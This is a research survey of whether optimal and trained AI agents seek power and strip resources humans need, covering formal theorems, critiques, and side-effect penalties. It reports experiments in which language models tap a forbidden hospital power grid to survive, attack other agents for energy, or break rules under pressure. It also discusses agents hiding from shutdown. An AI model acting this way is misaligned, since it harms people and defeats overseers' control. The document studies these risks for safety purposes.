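Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count goals in a more general setting. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward at each step that depends on its current state. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

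Here $\delta$ is the discount factor and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer affect the reward for its current state. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

In a smaller version of their main example, the agent can either shut itself down permanently or enter a room, where it can stay at the desk or the window or move between them. Suppose the reward for each of these three states is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The desk and the window each have a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

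These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If we knew that the agent's goal rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and count its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in different orders. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, the desk and the window in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward enters the room in the other four.

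The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the desk makes the desk best. Each permutation that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the room, and some permutations that favour the room are left over. The same reasoning works in any environment where one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another, provided that the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the agent's remaining possibilities. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, turning towards a ghost ends the game in a single state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures, so most permutations make it optimal to stay alive.

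It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path gives access to three destinations and another gives quicker access to two of them. The first path leads to a state with a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the second. But the second path is optimal for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals, because the agent usually wants one of the two destinations it can reach sooner.

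### What the count includes

We can apply this method to the paperclip machine, which can finish with anything from 0 to 10 paperclips if it leaves the forest standing, and anything from 0 to 13 if it burns the forest. The forest is gone in 14 of these 25 final states. If reward depends only on the final state and no two states have the same reward, the machine burns the forest under 56% of the permutations of those rewards.

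However, the machine needs the forest's energy in only three of those 14 states, the ones with 11, 12 or 13 paperclips. In the other 11, it could have made as many paperclips without burning the forest, so it burns the forest because its goal rewards a burned forest. The count therefore includes both goals for which the fire is a side effect and goals that reward the fire itself. If felling the forest took 6 units of energy, the machine could make at most 9 paperclips after burning it. Burning would still be optimal for about 48% of permutations, even though the forest would no longer supply any net energy.

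Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe.

They expect optimal policies to tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately because a broken vase leaves fewer options, which suggests some restraint.

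In his 2026 paper, Thorstad shows how easily the count can change. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing harmful. If our example had ten dreams as well as the desk and the window, the agent would enter Dreamland under ten-twelfths of the permutations. If real agents behaved like this, designers could make them safe by teaching them about Dreamland. But if real agents would treat all the dreams as much the same, then we can learn little from the number of states about whether they would enter Dreamland or avoid shutdown.

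This seems right, since a paperclip maximizer makes no paperclips in any of its dreams, and having more dreams to choose from wouldn't make sleep more attractive to it. But this reasoning depends on knowing something about the machine's goal, and the count was meant to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad also denies that an agent could easily have had a permuted version of its actual goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One of the two permutations of these values favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most permutations favour a crime without making him any more dangerous.

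Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting permutations doesn't show how hard it is.

### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent's choices if we knew only that it had some goal and maximised expected utility. In his model, each option gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An option gives more power if its set of lotteries is larger.

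His "random agent" gets its utility function from a process that treats all outcomes alike and rules nothing out, except that it almost never produces complete indifference. The agent breaks ties at random. Tarsney compares four ways in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another:

| The larger set contains | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the smaller set, and more | Chooses the larger set more often than not |
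| Every lottery in the smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | Almost always chooses the larger set |
| A copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Chooses the larger set at least as often |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses the larger set more often than not |

If money, energy or computing power help with every possible goal, they might give an agent spare capacity to pursue any of them. Tarsney notes that this requires a good deal of idealization, because most real choices close off some possibilities.

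If the paperclip machine's goal depends only on the number of paperclips, burning the forest adds 11, 12 and 13 to the numbers it can reach and removes none, as in the first row of the table. If we choose a goal over the 14 numbers at random, one of these new numbers ranks highest about 21% of the time, and the machine must burn the forest to reach it. Otherwise, burning the forest and leaving it alone tie. If the machine breaks ties at random, it burns the forest in about 61% of cases overall.

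If its goal can also refer to the forest, neither set contains the other, because the machine can't burn the forest and keep it. Only the comparison with relabelled outcomes still applies, and it gives the 56% we found earlier. (A machine that always prefers more paperclips burns the forest every time, but that is just one type of goal.)

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible options by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a version of his example with ten outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents:

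| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't say which option gives more power until we know which type of agent is more common.

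The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. With that power, the agent could get close to the best possible result, whatever its goals. Tarsney expects most agents to find the prospect tempting unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power would require large sacrifices. He thinks the prediction is much weaker in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power and trying to gain more power is risky. The region model resembles the case of near-absolute power because its agent can act everywhere at once and has no opponents who adapt.

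More power for one agent needn't mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends who order a pizza together and are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way. An agent that collects sunlight from bare rock also takes nothing from anyone, but when it burns some of $h$, nobody else can use what it burned.

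Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He thinks they might reliably have values that make them avoid seeking power or use it well.

### Thorstad's objections to the region model

Thorstad criticised the region model in detail in 2024, using a version that differs from the original in two ways. He allows only 1s to be burned, which raised the threshold for sparing the 1s in $h$ from 0.5 to 3 in our earlier test. He also sums utility over all time steps, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state.

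Adding up utility over time makes delay matter. Suppose the agent burns a 1 of weight $w$ so that it can set a 0 of weight $W$, and the burned bit would have counted for $T$ more steps. The agent loses $wT$. The new 1 appears one step later, so the agent gains $W(T-1)$ and comes out ahead if

$$w < W\,\frac{T-1}{T}$$

With two steps left, $w$ must be less than half of $W$, but with 100 steps left it only has to be less than 99% of $W$. The two ways of counting therefore give nearly the same answer when the agent has many steps left, and Thorstad's main objections don't depend on the difference.

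Thorstad is right that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect the human region to have a low weight, and that their agent's designers could give it a high one. If designers gave $h$ the largest of the three weights in our example, only the last two rows of the table would remain, and $h$ loses nothing in either. The theorems therefore don't show that any AI that we are likely to build would strip the places where people live.

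But designers of the Bit Universe can set a weight by writing down a number. The model can't show whether designers of a real system could do the same, so it doesn't support Thorstad's claim that this would be simple either. A high weight also isn't enough if the agent values the wrong state of the region, because it then changes the region to match.

Thorstad says that moral philosophers have long discussed whether a gain in one place can justify a loss in another. One example is the "utility monster", which benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that maximising total utility would mean giving it everything. A region with a very high weight is the equivalent in the Bit Universe. Philosophers who reject such outcomes have proposed giving priority to the worse off, capping utility, or forbidding certain acts altogether.

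He is right that the theorems introduce no new type of tradeoff. But some of the familiar answers protect only those to whom the agent already gives some weight. If $h$ has weight 0, multiplying that weight to give $h$ priority still yields 0. A rule against burning $h$ would work at any weight, but designers would have to get the agent to follow it.

Thorstad also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability $q$ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by $q$. In the original example, the agent's best total is 35 if it strips $h$ and 30 if it doesn't. If leaving $h$ alone has a $q$ of 1, the agent spares it when

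$$35q < 30$$

or when $q$ is below about 0.86. If it could reach 3,000 by stripping $h$, $q$ would have to be below 0.01. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh this protection too. His alternative is to have the agent ignore every act for which $q$ falls below some threshold. This works however large the gain, as long as the agent estimates $q$ well.

Thorstad says the argument supports fears of catastrophe only if a capable agent is likely to find and prefer an option that takes enough from $h$ to disempower humanity permanently. Theorems 2 and 3 don't establish this, since they guarantee only that the agent takes something.

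The Bit Universe results about exhausting $h$ partly fill the gap. But they take the weights and amounts of energy as given, and the model contains no probabilities for either, so the results can't show that the outcome is likely.

Thorstad complains that writers on this topic imagine an agent wise enough to overcome all human opposition but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer that knowing something is different from caring about it. Even if their agent knew exactly which pattern of bits the people in $h$ want, its best plan at a weight of 0 would still be to burn every bit in $h$, and greater intelligence would only help it carry out that plan.

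That answer explains how a clever agent could behave this way, but not why we should expect one to. Thorstad notes that existing systems reproduce many human moral judgments, so he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent one would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. He accepts that it might understand this and not care, but he wants an argument for expecting that. The region model doesn't provide one because it takes the agent's motives as an input.

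### Thorstad's current position

In June 2026 Thorstad mentioned the region model only briefly, as an exception, because most power-seeking theorems build on Turner and colleagues' model. A footnote points to a longer version of the paper, which argues against the region model. He now concentrates on Turner and colleagues and on the informal argument that people will build many misaligned systems that will seek catastrophic amounts of power. He accepts that training will produce some misalignment and that some of it may go unnoticed. But he thinks that as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, their goals will go wrong in fewer ways. In his view, no known example shows nearly as much error as the argument needs, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

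He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe, though he doesn't claim to have shown that AI is safe. He draws on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that very little follows if we assume almost nothing about machines' goals. On Gallow's account, machines would tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. But keeping its options open needn't lead an agent to disempower people, since that could leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

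Thorstad sums this up as "nothing from nothing", meaning that a strong conclusion about what machines will do needs strong assumptions about what they are like. The region model contains such an assumption, because it specifies how much weight the agent gives each region.

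## Do trained AI systems behave like these optimal agents?

The theorems describe an agent that finds the best available plan. Nobody can build such an agent for the real world, so engineers train systems instead. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts it so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The resulting policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, may be far from optimal.

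Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to strip the same regions of resources as a perfect one, but they concede that their model can't be used to determine when a limited agent would start to do so.

### Why a trained agent misses the best plan

One reason a trained system may behave differently from an optimal agent is that it may not look far enough ahead. A paperclip machine that considered only its next step would leave the forest standing, because the fuel would help it make paperclips only a step later. The agent in the Bit Universe would also see no immediate gain from burning a bit of $h$. The benefit of stripping one region for another comes later, so a short-sighted agent may do less of it than an optimal one.

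The opposite is true of a resource that the agent will need again. A far-sighted fishing fleet holds back where a short-sighted one would overfish. So before we count an empty sea as evidence for the region model, we have to ask whether the agent would have wanted the fish later.

Training also gives agents habits that suit the situations they trained in, and these habits can persist after they stop being useful. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent gained 1 point per apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. A shield earned no points, but it destroyed the first monster to touch the agent.

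One version of the agent trained only on games of 25 steps, where monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps had seen worlds without monsters and didn't make this mistake. Shields are a resource in the region model's sense, and an optimal agent has no reason to gather more of them once no monsters remain. The trained agent behaved as if shields were part of its goal, although the reward had never included them.

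### The agent that felled its own forest

Shah and colleagues also built a world with trees. It is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees, and the agent gets 1 point for each tree it chops down. While fewer than 10 trees are standing, a new one appears at each step with probability

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of trees left. This gives the following rates:

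| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 7 | 0.260 | 3.8 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 million steps |

If nine trees are standing and the agent cuts them all down, it gains 9 points that the forest would have supplied anyway in about 31 steps. It then waits a million steps, on average, for the next tree. The optimal policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

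The agent learned while acting in 256 copies of this world at once, and nobody reset the copies. At first it moved at random and rarely hit a tree, so most copies stayed full of trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the forests thinned. It kept chopping when only one to three trees were left, and most copies lost every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long time.

Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the forests and its reward recovered. By the end it almost ignored trees when six or fewer were left and chopped readily when there were seven or more, so the worlds usually held six to nine trees. Runs with other random seeds followed the same pattern. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

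Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent's earlier experience. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always brought more reward, so its experience was equally consistent with a goal of chopping as fast as possible and a goal of chopping sustainably.

This agent was not indifferent to the trees, since they were its only source of reward. It lost almost everything by felling them, whereas the agent in the Bit Universe raises its total by burning $h$. The policy that came closest to optimal was the later one, which kept the forest. The experiment is good evidence that a learning agent can do irreversible damage before it learns better, but it doesn't support the claim that optimal agents strip what they don't value. (It is also one of the very simple systems that Thorstad thinks such arguments lean on too heavily.)

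### Language models and a shared fishery

More recent experiments use language models as agents. A program describes the situation in words, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out. Many of these experiments build on GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) in which several models share a fishery, a pasture or a river.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for a variant in which the agents can't talk to each other. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 units remain, the pool collapses. The program tells each agent to maximise its long-run harvest.

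A single owner who knew that the twelfth round was the last would take 50 units in each of the first eleven rounds and all 100 in the twelfth, for a total of 650. An owner who took everything at once would get 100. An optimal owner would therefore also empty the pool, but only in the last round, because there would be no later rounds to save it for.

Many models used up the shared resource at the start. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, smaller models such as Llama-3-8B never sustained any of the three resources past the first month. Larger ones such as GPT-4o did better, but no model sustained the resource in all five runs of all three scenarios. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found a similar split in the fishery scenario. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and all the Llama and Qwen models typically took over 70% of the fish in the first month, and their fisheries lasted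 one or two months. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half, and their fisheries lasted all twelve months.

These agents needed the fish later, so depleting the stock early was not optimal either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most GovSim failures to agents being unable to reason about the long-term consequences of extraction. It also cites work in which agents that explicitly considered the future preserved the stock better.

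Agents that see ahead but distrust each other can empty the fishery just as short-sighted agents can. Suppose five agents could each take 10 units a round for eleven rounds and 20 in the twelfth and last, for a total of 130 each. An agent that grabs 60 in the first round destroys the pool and ends with 60, which is less than the 130 it would have had if everyone had held back. But in the eleventh round it can get 60 by grabbing and only 30 by waiting. If all five know when the game ends, they should expect a grab in the eleventh round, which gives them a reason to grab in the tenth, and so on back to the first. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which moves the problem to a shared energy supply, treats the draining as a self-defeating failure of coordination.

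Another successor, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), lets five agents write rules for their fishery as short programs and vote on them. In its hardest setting, the fish can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove members but almost never passed them, although doing so would have saved the rest of the group.

Most of these results come from older models. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests newer models on a game in which they have to work out an ecosystem's food web, competition and waste, and then stock it. The best score in each five-game trial averaged 79.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 69.4 for GPT-6 Astra, while the top human player reached 85.0. These scores don't measure collapse rates, but they suggest that current models can plan for a living stock much better than the models that emptied the fishery in a month.

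### One model with its own food supply

When a single agent manages a stock, distrust of other agents can't explain its behavior. In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each managed a supply of regrowing food in 10 trials of 100 steps. Neither model exhausted the supply, which both needed later, but both did worse than they could have. One harvested greedily enough to slow the regrowth, though with some moderation. The other let the food build up to its maximum and then took too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 and ended with 20 units in the supply.

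The same models failed much more severely in tests that did not involve regrowth. In one test, a model had to keep two quantities close to fixed targets, and its reward fell as either moved away. During one trial, GPT-4o mini had raised the second quantity 287 units above its target by step 28. From step 31 it added increasingly large amounts, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and was 10,984 units above the target.

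In another test, the model could split up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving everything to the first goal after ten steps and was still doing so at step 100. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance considerably, though some trials still failed.

This looks like the behavior of the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which pushes some features to extremes and lets others fall because its objective leaves them out. Here, though, the reward covered both goals, and the models lowered their own scores by neglecting one.

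Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest several explanations in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. The models may have a habit of copying the pattern of their recent actions instead of returning to their instructions. Or training may have given them a mistaken goal, by teaching them to add up objectives linearly, which makes it acceptable to pursue just one. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the sample is small.

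### Taking power from a hospital

The experiment closest to the indifferent agent is the survival game in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025). Four copies of the same model each use one unit of power per turn and have to last 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units. They can draw on a small shared battery or tap a city grid, which gives 10 units at a time and never runs out. The models are told that survival is their primary goal, that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people and is forbidden.

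Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models 10 times at each of three levels of starting power. The table gives the average number of taps per run for seven of the models, out of a total of 52 turns shared by four agents. The last column gives the share of agents that survived when they started with 10 units.

| Model | Taps, starting with 30 | Taps, starting with 15 | Taps, starting with 10 | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
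| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |

The agents didn't need the hospitals later, and what happened to the hospitals didn't affect the agents' survival, so in that respect the grid resembles region $h$. But we can't assume the models were indifferent to the grid. The instructions appealed to moral views the models could have picked up in training, and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid even though more than half of its agents shut down as a result.

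In the Bit Universe, an agent takes more from a region when energy is worth more elsewhere. Four of the models in the table fit this pattern, since they tapped the grid more each time their starting power was lower, though Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B hardly tapped it at all. But the amounts don't fit. An agent that started with 30 or 15 units could survive without any extra power, so more energy was worth nothing to it, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid 24.7 times. An optimal agent that cared only about survival and, even slightly, about the hospitals would never have tapped it, and one that was indifferent to the hospitals would have had no reason to prefer tapping to waiting.

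With 10 units at the start, each agent was 2.5 units short, and the battery held exactly enough for all four. If others had emptied the battery, an agent that was still short could survive only by tapping the grid, as in Theorem 2. Each agent needed at most one tap, so four per run would always have been enough, but Gemini 2.0 Flash made 36.

In its reasoning on the fifth turn of one run, a Gemini agent with 16 units of power described its power as "dangerously low", although it needed only about 9 to reach the end. This looks like poor arithmetic and a strong habit of topping up. An agent that planned better might have done less harm, even with the same attitude to hospitals.

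Instructions made a large difference. Mohammadi and Yavari told two of the models that they would feel guilty after tapping the grid. When the agents started with 30 units, Gemini's taps fell from 24.7 to 2.7 and Qwen's from 19.7 to 1.8. When they started with 10, Gemini's fell from 36.0 to 8.5 but Qwen's only from 31.3 to 20.8. Mohammadi and Yavari prefer a system that reports guilt to the model only after it has tapped. With 10 units, this worked much better for Qwen, which tapped 6.9 times, but with 30 units the instruction worked better for both models.

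Changing how a situation is described can affect a model's behaviour as much as a moral instruction. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents running out of energy could each attack the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the default instructions and in 16.7% when the instructions described a game. These figures are consistent with five and one out of six trials, so they are very rough. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either set of instructions. If GPT-4o had been maximising one fixed utility function, calling the situation a game shouldn't have changed its best plan, unless the model treated the word as information about the real consequences.

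Newer models still break rules under economic pressure. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases and found violations in 8.5% to 40.6% of them, depending on the model. The pressure came from users, other actors or the agent's own performance target, and only the last resembles the pressure on the agent in the region model. The overall rates combine all three sources, and the test isn't about resource depletion.

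### Telling a plan from a habit

Testing the theorems' prediction would require an agent that can use what it takes from a source, gains from taking it and won't need the source again. The experimenter would then vary the gain and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The paperclip machine would be a suitable test, because every optimal plan burns the forest when felling it takes 2 units of energy and none does when it takes 6. A system that burned the forest only when felling it took 2 units would be acting as the model predicts. One that burned it in both cases would be following a habit, like the agent that collected shields after the monsters had gone. None of these experiments makes that comparison with a source the agent doesn't need.

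A system that spared the forest in both cases would be harder to interpret. It might value trees, or it might have failed to notice that burning them would increase its reward. More training could correct that failure without changing whether the system values trees. In Shah and colleagues' world, the agent learned to preserve the forest with further training because its reward depended on having trees to chop. If the trees had been only fuel for making something else, the same improvement in planning could have led the agent to burn them.

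## Which changes to the agent's decision rule would stop it?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the behaviour they describe. Engineers can refrain from building powerful autonomous agents that maximise, or nearly maximise, a utility function. Or they can give the agent a utility function with the right incentives for the regions where people live. Soares has argued for combining the two.

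In the Bit Universe, the agent left region $h$ untouched when its goal rewarded the pattern the inhabitants wanted and gave that pattern enough weight. But the designers had to know what the pattern was. Much of the research on side effects is about finding a decision rule that limits damage even to things the designers forgot to mention.

A ban requires less knowledge than a full set of values. In the worked example, where $h$ has weight 0, the agent loses only 5 of its 35 if it is banned from using $h$. The designers still have to know that $h$ needs protection. They could forbid all irreversible changes instead, but burning a bit is irreversible in every region, so the agent would have no source of energy and would end with 0.

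### Charging for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a price instead of a ban. At every step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a comparison state, $d$ measures how far the world has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets the price. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, while a robot that crosses a room can walk round the vase. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the second saved by walking through the vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

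One possible measure is how hard it would be to get back to $s'$. But once the agent has done something irreversible, it can't get back at all, so it pays the maximum whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer relative reachability, which is the average loss of access to all possible states. If $R(x; y)$ is 1 when the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 when it can't, the measure is

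$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. (In a discounted version, $R$ is lower for states that take longer to reach.)

We can apply this to the 30 bits of the worked example. If we ignore the energy that flips require, an unburned bit could still end as 0, 1 or X, while a burned bit can only be X. So each burned bit cuts the number of reachable states to a third. If the agent pays once for each loss, its total payment after burning $k$ bits is

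$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{3^k}\right)$$

The penalty is $0.67\beta$ after one bit, $0.89\beta$ after two and more than $0.99\beta$ after five. It grows with the damage but soon levels off, so the later bits add almost nothing to it. The agent burns the same 15 bits as before, including all of $h$, if $\beta$ is below 35, and burns nothing if $\beta$ is above 35. No value of $\beta$ makes it spare $h$ and keep working.

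Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. That could protect $h$ if people's feedback showed that $h$ mattered. They also concede that nobody can compute the exact measure outside gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Their method compares states in pairs, and even our 30 bits have about $2 \times 10^{14}$ states.

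### Charging for changes in what the agent could achieve

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) look at how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They expect designers to make mistakes in the reward function and then correct them, but a correction doesn't help if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal needs. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one.

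The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most the agent could achieve under the $i$th of them if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The scale keeps the size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering. It can be the sum of the $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ or the penalty for a mild action that the designer picks.

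In the Bit Universe, we can use 30 auxiliary goals, each rewarding the agent for keeping one particular bit unburned. If the mild action is burning a single bit, the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda$ for every bit it burns in any region.

| Charge per burned bit | Bits burned | Where they come from | Total before charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 15 | All of $h$ and half of $a$ | 35 |
| 1 to 3 | 10 | Any mixture of $h$ and $a$ | 30 |
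| Above 3 | 0 | Nowhere | 0 |

The agent uses the first ten bits to set 1s in $b$, worth 3 each, and the other five to set 1s in $a$, worth 1 each. A penalty between 1 and 3 per bit would outweigh the value of the last five, but would give the agent no reason to avoid $h$. If it picked its ten bits at random from the 20 in $h$ and $a$, it would consume half of $h$ on average, and would leave all of $h$ intact about once in 185,000 tries.

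Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough by lowering $\lambda$ only until the agent starts to do something useful. In this example, that would not protect $h$, because the agent first does something useful when the penalty drops just below 3, and at that point it may take all ten bits from $h$.

A uniform charge helps when the agent can get what it wants with less destruction. If it had 20 units of free energy from elsewhere, it could fill $a$ and $b$ without burning anything, and even a tiny charge would stop it from burning $h$ for no gain. So a small charge is enough to break the ties behind Theorem 1. When the agent gains from the region, as in Theorem 2, the charge must exceed that gain.

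Designers who knew that $h$ mattered could restrict the auxiliary goals to the ten that concern $h$. The agent would then spare the region at any $\lambda$ above 0.5 and still reach 30. But Turner and colleagues want a method that works without such knowledge. In their gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. They conclude that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to correlate with its ability to pursue others. In the Bit Universe, though, random goals would protect $h$ no more than they protect $a$.

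An agent can also destroy a resource without penalty under some choices of auxiliary goals. Suppose the paperclip machine's only auxiliary goal is to make staples, each of which takes one unit of energy. It could make 13 staples if it burns the forest now, and it could still make 13 if it does nothing now and burns the forest at the next step. The difference is zero, so the machine receives no penalty for burning the forest. It would receive one if an auxiliary goal required living trees.

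AUP penalises increases in the agent's ability as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues include increases because an agent about to be switched off could hide, and would then be able to achieve far more than if it had done nothing. If only decreases counted, hiding would incur no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalising increases also discourages changes that people would welcome. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only decreases, so its agent is free to make improvements but lacks this safeguard against hiding.

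Recent work has mostly dealt with how strong to make a penalty. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap" in training. When the agent was penalised but got no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run, much as our agent stops work when the charge exceeds 3. *RLVP* avoids this by keeping the task reward as the main signal, giving credit for complying with the rules, and starting from demonstrations of compliant behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends AUP's penalty to other kinds of evaluation and adjusts its strength during use. The penalty rises after a bad outcome and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. This gives little protection if the first bad outcome is the loss of all of $h$.

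### What should the agent compare the world with?

Both penalties measure change from some comparison state. The starting state is a natural choice if nothing changes unless the agent changes it. But most of the world changes by itself, and an agent that is penalized for every change from the starting state has a reason to stop those changes. If people living in the forest cut firewood, the agent might stop them.

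Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Agents that used relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline knocked the dish off, because it can't be restored once the customer has eaten it.

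The agent could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer receives a penalty for that. But this comparison creates a different problem, called offsetting. For example, the agent might get a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. So it saves the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

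Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step, a method called stepwise inaction. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the same method.

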